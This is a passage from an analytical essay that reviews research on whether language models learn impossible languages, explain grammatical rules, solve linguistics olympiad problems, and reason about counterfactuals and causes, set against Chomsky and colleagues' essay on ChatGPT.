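A perfect learner would therefore reach the same perplexity on both, so GPT-2's higher perplexity must come from its own limits. Bowers and Mitchell can still say that these limits reflect only the complexity of the rule. Kallini and colleagues suspect a more specific cause, which they call information locality. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, which helps a network that predicts text from left to right. Shuffling moves such words apart, which would explain why GPT-2 did better when the shuffling stayed within smaller windows. People also process speech one word after another, so they may have a similar preference, but it would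 not be a preference for grammar as such.

Hunter's objection concerns the counting languages. Their marker comes four words after the verb, while in the comparison language it comes right next to the verb. GPT-2's difficulty may therefore have come from the distance and not from the counting. Linguists say that humans handle distant relationships well when these depend on constituents and badly when they depend on counting. To test for the same difference, Hunter proposed comparing two languages that both move the marker away from the verb:

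- **Counting:** He clean it with a big S red broom.
- **Constituents:** He clean it S with a big red broom.

In the constituent language, the marker follows the verb's object, however long it is, so "He clean the bookshelf that is messy" would have its marker at the end. A network with a human-like preference should learn this rule more easily than a counting rule. Hunter didn't predict the result, and warned that linguists disagree about how to analyze some of the sentences a program would have to rewrite. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, welcomed these pairs and asked which kinds of language model would show the difference. Until researchers compare such pairs, they can't tell from the counting results whether a network prefers constituents to counting.

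### Results beyond English

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four language families and on shuffled and reversed versions of each, with three training runs per version. All the texts were translations of the same sentences, about ten million words in English. In 11 of the languages, the real version had lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.353). In French, Italian and Portuguese, the advantage over the mildest shuffles faded as training went on.

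However, the real languages did not form a separate group. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort real from impossible languages by perplexity alone, and it scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. This objection is weaker than it looks because perplexity also depends on how a program splits each language into tokens. Comparing Turkish with altered Turkish is therefore more informative than comparing it with altered English.

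Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, also made comparisons within languages but got a different answer. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on six altered versions of each. If GPT-2 favored real languages, the real version should have had lower average perplexity in most of the 54 comparisons. It did in 28, close to the half expected by chance (p = 0.892). The real version had lower perplexity than a version with neighboring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages. But it did not have lower perplexity than the fully reversed version in seven languages, or than a version with only the first and third tokens exchanged in seven.

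The two studies contradict each other on reversed English, which Yang and colleagues found harder than real English and Ziv and colleagues found easier. Ziv and colleagues split text only at spaces, whereas Yang and colleagues used a separate, ready-made method for each language. The amount of training text and several training settings also differed. Ziv and colleagues concede that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that such technicalities should not matter if ease of learning explains which languages exist. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it also weakens their own negative result.

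In many of Ziv and colleagues' comparisons, the two learning curves almost coincided, so counting which one was lower gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. Their result is equally consistent with no preference and with a weak preference that appears under some conditions.

Perplexity can also mislead when an alteration makes a text more regular. Yang and colleagues rearranged only the words within noun phrases, using an order found in no known language, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." The rearranged text had lower perplexity than the original in all four languages tested, although the difference was significant only in English. This is probably because real languages have exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days," and the strict rearrangement removed them. A further test checked whether each network gave higher probability to sentences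 in the order it had learned than to the same sentences in the other order. Networks trained on orders that no language uses did worse on this test than those trained on real languages.

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tested languages that are merely implausible. Languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, nearly always put "in" before "the house." Languages that put the verb last, such as Japanese, usually do the opposite. Xu and colleagues broke five regularities of this kind, one at a time, in 100 million words of English and 100 million of Japanese. They trained GPT-2 small and a network that fills in missing words, with three runs each. Their results depended strongly on the measure:

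| Measure | Comparisons in which the real language did significantly better |
|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 of 10 |
| Perplexity over the whole of training | 5 of 5 in English, 0 of 5 in Japanese |
| Choosing the correct word order | 10 of 10 |
| General tests of grammar | 6 of 10 |

So the networks mostly learned the implausible languages, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the altered text could account for part or even all of their findings. The program that swapped the phrases was typically right about 80% of the time, and only a little over half the time for sentences with verbs like "was."

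### Larger models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than ChatGPT had in 2023. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports a test on models with billions. After further training on samples of impossible languages, the models performed about as well on those languages as on possible ones, while models with only millions did significantly worse. The proposed reason is that large models use meaning better and so depend less on word order. This is the best experimental support so far for the essay's claim about systems of ChatGPT's size.

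But the large models had already learned ordinary language before they were given an impossible one. That makes them more like the German adults in the brain-imaging study than like infants. Those adults also learned impossible Italian about as well as real Italian. Training a large model on an impossible language from the start would allow a closer comparison with infants.

Some small transformers do better on impossible text than on English. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to give transformers a human-like bias before they see any language. It measures the bias by subtracting the penalty on English from the penalty on an impossible language, so a negative number means that the impossible language was easier. In one of the tests, the number was negative under every condition. The paper's explanation is that transformers are good at connecting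 words that are far apart, whether or not a human language would connect them.

None of this makes the models "unlimited" learners, as the essay called them. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) argues, as Kodner and colleagues do, that every learner needs built-in preferences, because without them it could only repeat what it had read. Bowers and Mitchell cite mathematical results showing that any method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They use these results to play down GPT-2's failures, but the results also mean the essay's literal claim is false of every learning program.

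Researchers still dispute whether the models' preferences resemble human ones. Chemla and Nefdt warn against reading too much into a resemblance, because engineers have tried a vast number of designs and kept the ones that handle language well. Futrell and Mahowald, like Kallini and Potts, now want to replace the yes-or-no test with a study of which languages a model learns easily and what preferences would produce that pattern. This is a sensible way to study learning, but it gives up the sharp boundary between possible and impossible languages that Chomsky's argument needs, so it can't quickly refute that argument.

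### Two senses of "impossible"

The essay uses the claim about languages to support a much broader one, that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible." But "impossible" has a different meaning in each claim. An impossible language is one that human children can't acquire, such as one that puts "not" after the third word of a sentence. No law of physics prevents creatures on another planet from speaking it, whereas the laws of nature do rule out an apple that hovers when someone lets go of it. Even if language models learned every impossible language perfectly, they might still be able to tell which events can happen.

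A learner can learn two languages equally well and still tell them apart. A network that had mastered both English and reversed English could easily sort sentences of one from sentences of the other. Hunter understands the counting rule well enough to write new sentences with it, and also knows that no human language has such a rule. Being unable to learn a rule doesn't give a learner the knowledge that it is impossible. Universal grammar, if it exists, keeps children from acquiring counting rules, but linguists still had to compare languages to find out that such rules are impossible.

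In an email that Yang and colleagues quote, Chomsky joked about a two-word theory of physics, "Anything goes." But the joke compares a theory with a learner. A student who arrives at university able to learn either Newton's physics or Aristotle's can still rule one out after studying the evidence. Similarly, a network's ability to learn many languages before training doesn't show what it will accept after training. The joke is a much stronger objection to someone who offers the untrained network as a theory of which languages humans can speak.

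A defender of the essay could appeal to its parallel between language and science. If networks lack the limits that guide children to the right grammar, they may also lack whatever guides scientists to the right theory. Vafa and colleagues' experiment with simulated planets gives this some support. But the changes that later brought a network much closer to Newton's law were very general and none resembled a universal grammar, so the preferences that help someone learn a language need not be the same ones that help them discover a physical law.

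A defender of Chomsky could also drop the point about languages and argue that a model trained on text cannot judge what is possible beyond what people have written. Asking models about events that could not happen would test this separate claim.

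## Can language models explain the rules of a language?

Chomsky and colleagues wrote that because programs like ChatGPT "cannot explain the rules of English syntax," they may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to." ChatGPT read the sentence correctly on the day their essay appeared, but that is weak evidence that it could explain anything. Better tests require models to state rules, including rules of languages they have never seen. Most models released before late 2024 did badly on them. In 2026, one model earned a score equivalent to a gold medal at the International Linguistics Olympiad, partly for its written explanations.

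### The stubborn sentence

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill," John would talk to Bill. Without "Bill," the sentence means that John is too stubborn for anyone to talk to.

John does the eating in both "John ate an apple" and "John ate", and the listener takes the second to mean that he ate something or other. The essay warned that a program would extend this pattern to "John is too stubborn to talk to" and wrongly conclude that John will not talk to someone or other.

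The analogy fails because "talk to" needs an object and "eat" doesn't, which is why "John ate" is a complete sentence but "John talked to" is not. In "John is too stubborn to talk to," the object of "to" must therefore be John, the only candidate. He can't also be the talker, because English would then require "himself," so the talker must be people in general.

This reasoning also predicts that a verb like "eat," which can appear with or without an object, will allow two readings. "The chicken is too hot to eat" does have two: the food is too hot for us to eat, or the bird is too hot to want its feed.

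The essay argues that programs may misread the sentence because they can't explain the rules. Nearly all English speakers understand the sentence, but very few could give the explanation above. A program might likewise read it correctly without being able to explain it.

On March 8, 2023, a user called justkevin gave ChatGPT the sentence and posted the result on the forum MetaFilter, in a thread titled *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT correctly answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, which makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him.

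The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, warned that single examples prove little because ChatGPT's answers are so unreliable. Marcus agreed with the essay's overall point, but his warning applies to ChatGPT's successes as well as its failures. The sentence is also a poor test now, because the answer is almost certainly in later models' training text. Linguists had discussed the sentence in print for decades, and the essay itself gives the right reading.

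### Drawing trees

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, asked models to do some of the work of linguists. The February 2025 version of their paper compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a preview of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Each of the four tasks had 30 items, all newly written:

- **Ambiguity:** Draw both structures of a sentence such as "Eliza wanted her cast out." (Eliza may want a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled.)
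- **Recursion:** Find a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, draw the structure and add another layer.
- **Movement:** Show where a displaced phrase belongs. In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" goes with "arrive."
- **Sound rules:** Read 40 words of an invented language and state the rule behind a pattern in their sounds.

The drawings were tree diagrams, which group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Three linguistics graduate students graded every answer, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

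| What the model had to produce | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Tree for a recursive sentence | 87% | about 36% |
| Tree showing movement | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| The setting in which a sound rule applies | 63% | under 14% |

The models nearly always recognized that a sentence was ambiguous, but every sentence in that part of the test was ambiguous, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Drawing syntax trees is a more informative test because the model has to put every word in the right place. GPT-4's tree for "When do you think she will arrive?" had an extra "think she" at the end.

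One recursion item was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." When asked to add another layer of nesting, o1 wrote "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." This is hard to read but grammatical. It means that Nietzsche admired a philosopher whose prose expressed an unprecedented worldview. People almost never write sentences nested this deeply, so o1 is unlikely to have learned the pattern from many examples.

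The movement task comes closest to testing the essay's claim. It included sentences like "John is tough to please," in which, as in the "stubborn" sentence, the subject is understood as the object of a later verb. Across all types of movement, o1 got 28 of 30 trees right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each got six. The essay's remark about English syntax was therefore roughly accurate for the models of its time but soon became outdated.

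Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 did better because it works through a problem in steps. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, since o1 may have differed from the older models in other ways.

### A problem in an invented language

Linguistics textbooks contain many syntax trees for English sentences. A model tested on new sentences can't copy a tree outright, but it can still adapt the analysis of a similar sentence. If researchers invent a language, no text about it exists, so the model has to find the pattern in the words it is given. Beguš and colleagues also included some patterns that are rare in real languages and that linguists seldom discuss.

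These seven words come from one of their languages:

affo, amessi, pozzija, uvvilis, ahtapo, hao, kurx

The problem concerns fricatives, which are sounds made by forcing air through a narrow gap. The ones in this problem are *f*, *v*, *s*, *z*, *h* and *x* (the last sound in the Scottish word "loch"). Only some are doubled. To state the rule, a solver has to say which sounds double and in which contexts, and check each proposed rule against all the words.

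| Proposed rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fricatives double before a vowel. | The *h* in "hao" is single. |
| Fricatives double after a vowel. | The *h* in "ahtapo" and the last *s* in "uvvilis" are single. |
| All consonants double between vowels. | The *p* in "ahtapo" and the *l* in "uvvilis" are single. |
| Fricatives double between vowels. | None |

Linguists write the last rule roughly as

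fricative → doubled / vowel __ vowel

where the slash means "in this setting" and the blank marks the position of the fricative.

Like Norvig's handshake formula, the rule covers cases that are not on the list. It excludes "afo" as a possible word. It also predicts that a hypothetical ending "-a" would turn "uvvilis" into "uvvilissa," with a double *s*, but "kurx" into "kurxa," with a single *x*, because the sound before the *x* is not a vowel.

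o1 stated this rule correctly. Llama 3.1 proposed that the consonants double before a vowel, which "hao" contradicts. GPT-4 said that fricatives double before unstressed vowels, although nothing in the word list shows stress. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the doubling and listed several other sound changes.

The models differed mainly in identifying the setting in which the sounds changed. Across the 30 languages, o1 identified it correctly in 19, and no other model did so in more than four. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 did about equally well at saying which sounds changed and what they became, because the instructions had already named the sounds to look at.

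### Linguistics olympiads

In a linguistics olympiad, secondary-school students receive a small set of words or sentences from a language they probably don't know. They work out the language's rules, use them to translate new examples, and usually have to explain the rules too. The problems require no prior knowledge of the language.

Early results with AI were hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that o1 completely solved 19 puzzles from the British olympiad. Only three were at the advanced level, and most were about well-documented languages, so o1 may have translated from memory without using the examples. *LingBench++* (2025) notes that scoring only the final answers can't show whether a model applied a rule or guessed from surface patterns.

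In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) addressed both issues. They tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which the organizers had kept secret. Members of the official jury then graded five sets of AI answers without knowing which system had written them. They used the students' marking schemes, which give separate points for explaining the rules.

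Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100. The lowest gold-medal score that year was 70.0, and the model would have placed fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The jury gave both models about four points more than automatic scoring did, which gave no credit for a correct explanation.

Weaker systems did far worse. Even when Sánchez and colleagues used the answer key to pick the best answers from four mid-sized models that anyone can download, the combined score was only 20.3. The winning entry in a contest for small models, limited to 30 minutes on one modest chip, scored 5.9. In that contest, prompting a model to reason step by step lowered its automatic score by about 1.6 points on average, and none of the ten best entries used such a prompt.

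The olympiad languages are real, so the models could have been trained on text about them. In multiple-choice tests, nine large models answered 73% to 94% of background questions about the languages correctly and recognized 38% to 75% of real words, compared with 25% for guessing. When Sánchez and colleagues removed each language's name and background from the problems, Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by three points, well within the range that chance could produce.

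Removing this information clearly lowered the average score only in the Yélî Dnye problem, where the name itself is a clue because "dnye" means "language." The test had too few problems to rule out a moderate benefit from earlier knowledge. But recall is unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores, because Yélî Dnye was the hardest language for the models even though it is among the tested languages with the most material online.

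The jury also found faults in the explanations. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini wrote that the language forms names of objects by repeating color words. When asked directly in a later question how color words are formed, it gave the correct account instead, that some come from repetition and others from comparison. In the Komnzo problem, no model identified the "-a-" that appears in verbs about the less recent past. Some explanations added unnecessary sound changes, and others gave an example where the jury wanted a rule.

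Students tended to give one compact analysis of all the data, whereas the models more often worked question by question. The models' explanations are therefore worse by Kitcher's standard, which favors covering many facts with few patterns, even where their translations are right. This is partly a result of the test's design, because the organizers asked for a separate explanation for each question.

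### Applying a theory and devising one

Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human Expert* (2025) reported on o1's results and noted that no model had yet produced anything original about language. David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the results seemed to refute linguists who say that language models are "not really doing language." But he said that the models have some trouble generalizing because of how engineers train them.

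The objection that models only apply what linguists have already worked out is strongest for the syntactic trees. Beguš and colleagues told the models to use X-bar theory, which comes from Chomsky's own tradition and is described in detail in textbooks. A model that draws such a tree correctly can apply the theory to a new sentence, but it did not have to discover it.

Finding a rule is harder than using one that someone else has stated. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes LINGGYM, a test in which models choose the missing word in sentences from 18 languages with few written resources. Without grammatical information, the models did only slightly better than chance, and all of them improved with it. The low scores do not show that the models cannot find rules, because they may have had too little evidence without that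 information.

The invented languages and olympiad problems require a solver to find rules. o1 could not have read the doubling rule anywhere, although textbooks had supplied the concepts of a vowel and a fricative. Linguists who describe a new language usually work the same way, using concepts that others developed. The essay's remark about English syntax sets no higher standard than this. Elsewhere, though, the essay says that the human mind seeks "to create explanations," and a new theory of grammar would be much better evidence of that ability.

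These problems are also easier than research in that the problem setters choose the data so that a solution exists and a solver can find it. A linguist working with speakers of an undescribed language has to decide what to ask and which differences matter, and may be looking for a pattern that isn't there.

Even a perfect set of rules for a language would be a description, not an explanation, in Chomsky's 1965 sense, because it would not show how children learn those rules. None of these tests required a model to show this. Beguš and colleagues suggest testing whether models can find theoretical solutions that no linguist has proposed.

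## Can language models say what would have happened otherwise, and why?

Language models have become much better at formal questions about what would have happened otherwise. GPT-4 answered about 62% of counterfactual questions correctly in a large 2023 test. In 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 90% to 94% of similar questions correctly when it reasoned before answering. Part of that gain may come from patterns in how researchers wrote the questions. In longer explanations of imagined situations, models still leave out steps and revert to what actually happened.

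### The apple again

One reader asked ChatGPT about dropping an apple, the essay's own example, and reported online that it had no trouble with the question. According to the reader, ChatGPT brought up gravity and gave the acceleration, 9.8 meters per second squared, without being asked about either. The reader described the answer but did not post it, so this is weaker evidence than the posted reply about stubborn John.

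The main objection is that ChatGPT could have recalled even a perfect answer from a physics textbook. An examiner can make recall less useful by changing the situation. If someone lets go of an apple at the bottom of a swimming pool, it rises. Gravity pulls harder on the water than on an equal volume of apple, so the water sinks and pushes the apple up. Without gravity, the apple would stay where it was. Having memorized the sentence "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity" would not help a program explain this.

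But some textbook probably discusses floating apples too, and one good answer may be luck. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* argued that people cannot tell what ChatGPT can do from how engineers build it, and can find out only by "testing it, and then testing the next version when it changes." Researchers soon ran such tests with thousands of questions.

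### Questions with calculated answers

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on identifying causal relationships, answering counterfactual questions and determining what caused particular events. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, objected that studies of this kind treat a model as a store of causal knowledge. A model trained on text about hot stoves burning people can answer a question about what would have happened if someone had not touched one, even if it cannot reason about causes that its training text never mentions.

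Zhijing Jin and another group released CLadder the same year in an attempt to separate reasoning from knowledge. A program generates a small system of causes and a yes-or-no question about it, then calculates the right answer. The 10,112 questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Some use ordinary stories, some contain absurd claims such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits," and others use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet."

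In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2025) asks whether talent affects how hard students work at elite institutions, where both talent and effort help students get in. Among those admitted, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66, meaning that the more talented students tend to work less hard. The correct answer is no, because students with little talent get in only if they work hard, so admission alone produces the correlation. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models tested, first answered yes because the correlation was large. It changed its answer after the other model, Qwen3, pointed out the effect of selection.

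In 2023, GPT-4 scored lower on each of Pearl's levels than on the one before, even when told to work through the problem in steps. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that it correctly answered 83.4% of the questions about seeing and 67.5% of those about doing. Vamosi reports 62.05% for questions about imagining. Guessing would give about 50%. These results supported the essay, since the model did worst on the questions closest to the essay's definition of explanation.

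Later models narrowed the gap. In Vamosi's tests, a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on modest hardware answered 71.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly on its own and 80.4% after debating its answers with DeepSeek-R1. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, GPT-4 71.0% and GPT-5.5 94.7%.

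### Which causes fit the evidence?

CLadder's questions describe the system of causes. Jin, Liu and colleagues designed a harder task, Corr2Cause, in which a model must infer the causes from statistics alone. Each item lists which of its two to six variables correlate and gives a causal claim. The claim counts as valid only if it is true in every causal structure that fits the list. Each item also includes the assumption that there are no hidden variables, which makes some items solvable.

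A and B are "independent given C" if they have no link among cases with the same value of C.

| What the statistics show | Structures that fit | "A directly causes C" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each correlate with C but not with each other | A → C ← B | Valid |
| All three correlate, but A and B are independent given C | A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B | Not valid |

In the top row, A and B would correlate if C caused both or if one influenced the other through C. They do not correlate, so both must cause C. In the bottom row, A causes C in only one of the three structures, so the claim might be false.

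To solve such an item, a model has to distinguish causal structures that are possible given the evidence from those that are not. This is close to what Chomsky and colleagues said programs like ChatGPT could not do.

Most of the claims are not valid, so a program that always rejected them would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

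The F1 score combines precision, the share of claims the model accepts that are valid, and recall, the share of valid claims that it accepts. A model that rejects every claim scores zero, and random guessing scores about 20. GPT-4 scored 29, and none of the 17 models scored above 33.

In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and it scored 66. When they split the task into four stages, its score rose to 84 and it judged 95% of the claims correctly. Their prompts told the model to follow a standard statistical method for finding causes, an instruction GPT-4 had not received in 2023. The results are therefore evidence that o3-mini could carry out a method people had devised, but not that it would have thought of the method itself.

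### Reasoning or recall?

Researchers test whether a model is relying on recall by changing details that should not affect reasoning. Replacing "smoking" with a made-up word like "zory" should lower the model's score if it has memorized facts about smoking, and rewording the questions should lower it if the model has memorized their wording.

Models from 2023 often failed these checks. Jin and colleagues trained several models further on Corr2Cause items, and one reached an F1 of 95, which fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims without changing their meaning. A version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. These models had learned surface features of the items. The staged prompts of 2024 and 2025 involve no such training. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*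 (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues found that the gains from such prompts survived both kinds of change.

Invented words no longer cause trouble on CLadder either. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four published sets of questions, including those with invented words and those that contradict common sense. The model cannot have answered the questions with invented words by recalling facts about the things they describe, because those things do not exist.

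The model could still have learned patterns from the program that generated the questions. CLadder has been public since 2023, so copies may well be in the training text of later models. Clarke and colleagues cite other researchers who saw o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produce text in CLadder's style without being asked to.

They found that many answers can be guessed from those habits. A typical question gives the recovery rates with and without a treatment and asks whether giving the treatment would help. Comparing the two rates nearly always produces the right answer. But this confuses observing who gets a treatment with giving it, the mistake that made a harmful drug look helpful in Bareinboim and colleagues' invented example. The comparison usually works because the CLadder program rarely generates a question in which that mistake changes the answer.

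Clarke and colleagues tested how far such habits could take a system that does no causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many small decision trees, using only surface features of the questions, such as their length, the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appeared. It answered 87% of the questions correctly.

The researchers also deleted the description of what causes what, which most of the questions need to have a definite answer. The scores of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns and that high scores on CLadder are not evidence of causal reasoning.

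The conclusion about CLadder is sound, but the deletions are weaker evidence about the models. If comparing two numbers is enough to answer a question, a model that could use the causal description doesn't need to. A model may also do better than chance with a number missing by guessing sensibly. If 90% of treated patients recovered and the rate for untreated patients is missing, "the treatment helps" is a better guess than "it does not."

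Clarke and colleagues' own results for individual question types also fit poorly with the idea that the models rely on the same patterns as the random forest.

| System | All questions | Counterfactuals with exact rules | Selection questions, like the one about talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4% | 70.1% | 56.9% |
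| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 100.0% |

The selection questions have the simplest pattern in the collection. The program's answer is always no to "does X affect Y" and always yes to "does X not affect Y." The random forest learned this pattern perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of these questions wrong, so it evidently had not learned it.

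On counterfactual questions with deterministic rules, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 got 94% right when it reasoned first. GPT-5.5 may have used a subtler pattern that the random forest's features missed, but nobody has identified one. These deterministic questions are also the ones most like the essay's sentence about the apple and gravity.

The same column shows how much it matters whether a model reasons before answering. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning, it did only slightly better than GPT-4. Answers without reasoning can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question a hundred times, and it was right every time. After they deleted "hard" from "hard-working," it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question about other things, it was right only 8% of the time. GPT-5.2 was apparently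 answering without reasoning, because with reasoning it got 99% of this type of question right.

### A test that new models fail

If models had learned to reason about causes, they should do well on similar questions from another source. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented events. A shortened example would be "Ziklo causes Blim, and Blim causes Trop. Would Trop occur if not Ziklo?" The intended answer is no, assuming nothing else could cause Blim or Trop. The real questions involve five to nine events, and some events need two causes together.

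GPT-4o answered 52.8% of Chen and colleagues' questions correctly when simply asked, and 75.8% when told to work in steps. The researchers then devised a procedure that made models infer the starting conditions, change one of them, follow the consequences and check the result. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another 2024 model, scored 89.9% with this procedure.

In 2026, Clarke and colleagues asked newer models the same questions and requested one-word answers. Every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over.

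The result is hard to interpret, because taken at face value it would mean that GPT-5.5 cannot follow a chain of causes that much weaker models from 2024 could follow with guidance. Requiring a one-word answer probably hurt the models that answered at once, but the models that reasoned first should have been able to work through the chain before answering. Some models may not have assumed that the listed causes were the only ones, since in everyday English "the wind causes apples to fall" does not imply that apples stay on the tree in calm weather.

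CounterBench isn't a clean test. The random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder's surface features got 79.1% of CounterBench's questions right, so these questions also contain patterns that give away the answers. Someone would have to read the models' wrong answers to find out what went wrong.

### When the premise is false

Invented words keep a model from relying on what it already knows. A more demanding test uses questions where that knowledge suggests the wrong answer, such as arithmetic in base nine. Each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 25 + 17 is 43, but anyone who adds in base ten out of habit will say 42. An examiner can also change a law of physics, for instance by supposing that gravity pushes things apart, and ask what would happen to the apple.

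Prior knowledge can mislead models on such tasks. Clarke and colleagues report that Nathaniël de Leeuw and others tested models in 2025 on arithmetic that gave symbols unfamiliar meanings. The models used the usual meanings instead of applying the new rules. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar problem in causal reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered between 90% and 100% of the causal questions correctly when the description agreed with their prior knowledge, but the paper treats this as the easy case and conflicts with prior knowledge as the harder one. For example, if someone supposes that water kills a certain plant and asks what would have happened had nobody watered it, the model must set aside its prior knowledge about plants. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, summarize other research from 2025 in which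 models often went back to the real world's rules when an imagined premise contradicted them.

These results give an unexpected answer to the essay's remark that ChatGPT can learn that the earth is flat as easily as it can learn that the earth is round. A model can learn a claim without endorsing it. To predict the next word in both a flat-earth pamphlet and a geography textbook, a model has to learn what both kinds of writer say. It endorses one of the claims only if it asserts that claim when asked what shape the earth is and relies on it to answer other questions, such as how long a flight will take.

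The essay's standard for explanation requires people to consider claims they reject. On the same day, upright sticks of equal height cast noon shadows of different lengths in Cairo and Oslo. One explanation is that the earth's surface curves. If the earth were flat and the sun very far away, the shadows would be equally long. To give that explanation, a person has to work out what would follow from a flat earth. The essay therefore presents as a defect an ability that is part of meeting its own standard.

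A model asked to reason from a false premise can make two kinds of error. It can treat the premise as true outside the hypothetical, or it can stop applying the premise partway through. The essay's concern is the first error. The studies of false premises mostly found the second, with models answering from facts they had learned in training even when the question told them to set those facts aside.

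The remark still partly applies to text prediction alone. The training penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true, so a network trained only on flat-earth pamphlets would presumably output flat-earth claims. A network trained on all kinds of text needs some way to choose between the pamphlets and the textbooks. Further training that rewards correct answers provides one. Consistency can provide another, because a round earth fits with what the training data says about time zones, eclipses and satellites.

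### Impossible or only unlikely?

A sentence's probability is a poor guide to whether the event it describes could happen. "The apple fell into the mayor's hat" and "The apple hung in the air after she let go" are both rare in newspapers, but only the second describes an event that breaks a law of nature. Hovering objects are common in fantasy novels, probably more so than mayors' hats. To distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones, a model must account for what prevents the event and which world the text describes.

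On Corr2Cause, o3-mini correctly judged 95% of the claims by working out which causal structures the statistics ruled out. The letters A, B and C gave it no information about which structure is more common in the world. The result counts against the essay's broad statement that such programs are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible. It only concerns what is possible given a short list of facts, not what the laws of nature allow.

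### Longer explanations

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder and similar tests supply everything a model needs. Each question states what causes what and gives the numbers. Outside such tests, people who ask what would have happened otherwise rarely have a list of the relevant causes, and finding those causes is much of the work of explaining.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They took the questions from sources such as *xkcd What If*, a series that uses physics to answer absurd questions, and alternative history forums. The questions have no single correct answer, so they graded the explanations. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into a chain of causes and effects and checked whether the text stated every link. It then graded the answer against a list of requirements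 for that question, such as staying true to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and respecting physical or social constraints.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, averaging 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the lowest score was 52.0. Answers often left gaps between a cause and its supposed effect, broke into unconnected pieces, or gradually abandoned the imagined premise. GPT-5.5 supported 73% of its causal links in questions about science and technology but only 57% in those about history and society, where fewer firm laws limit what could follow.

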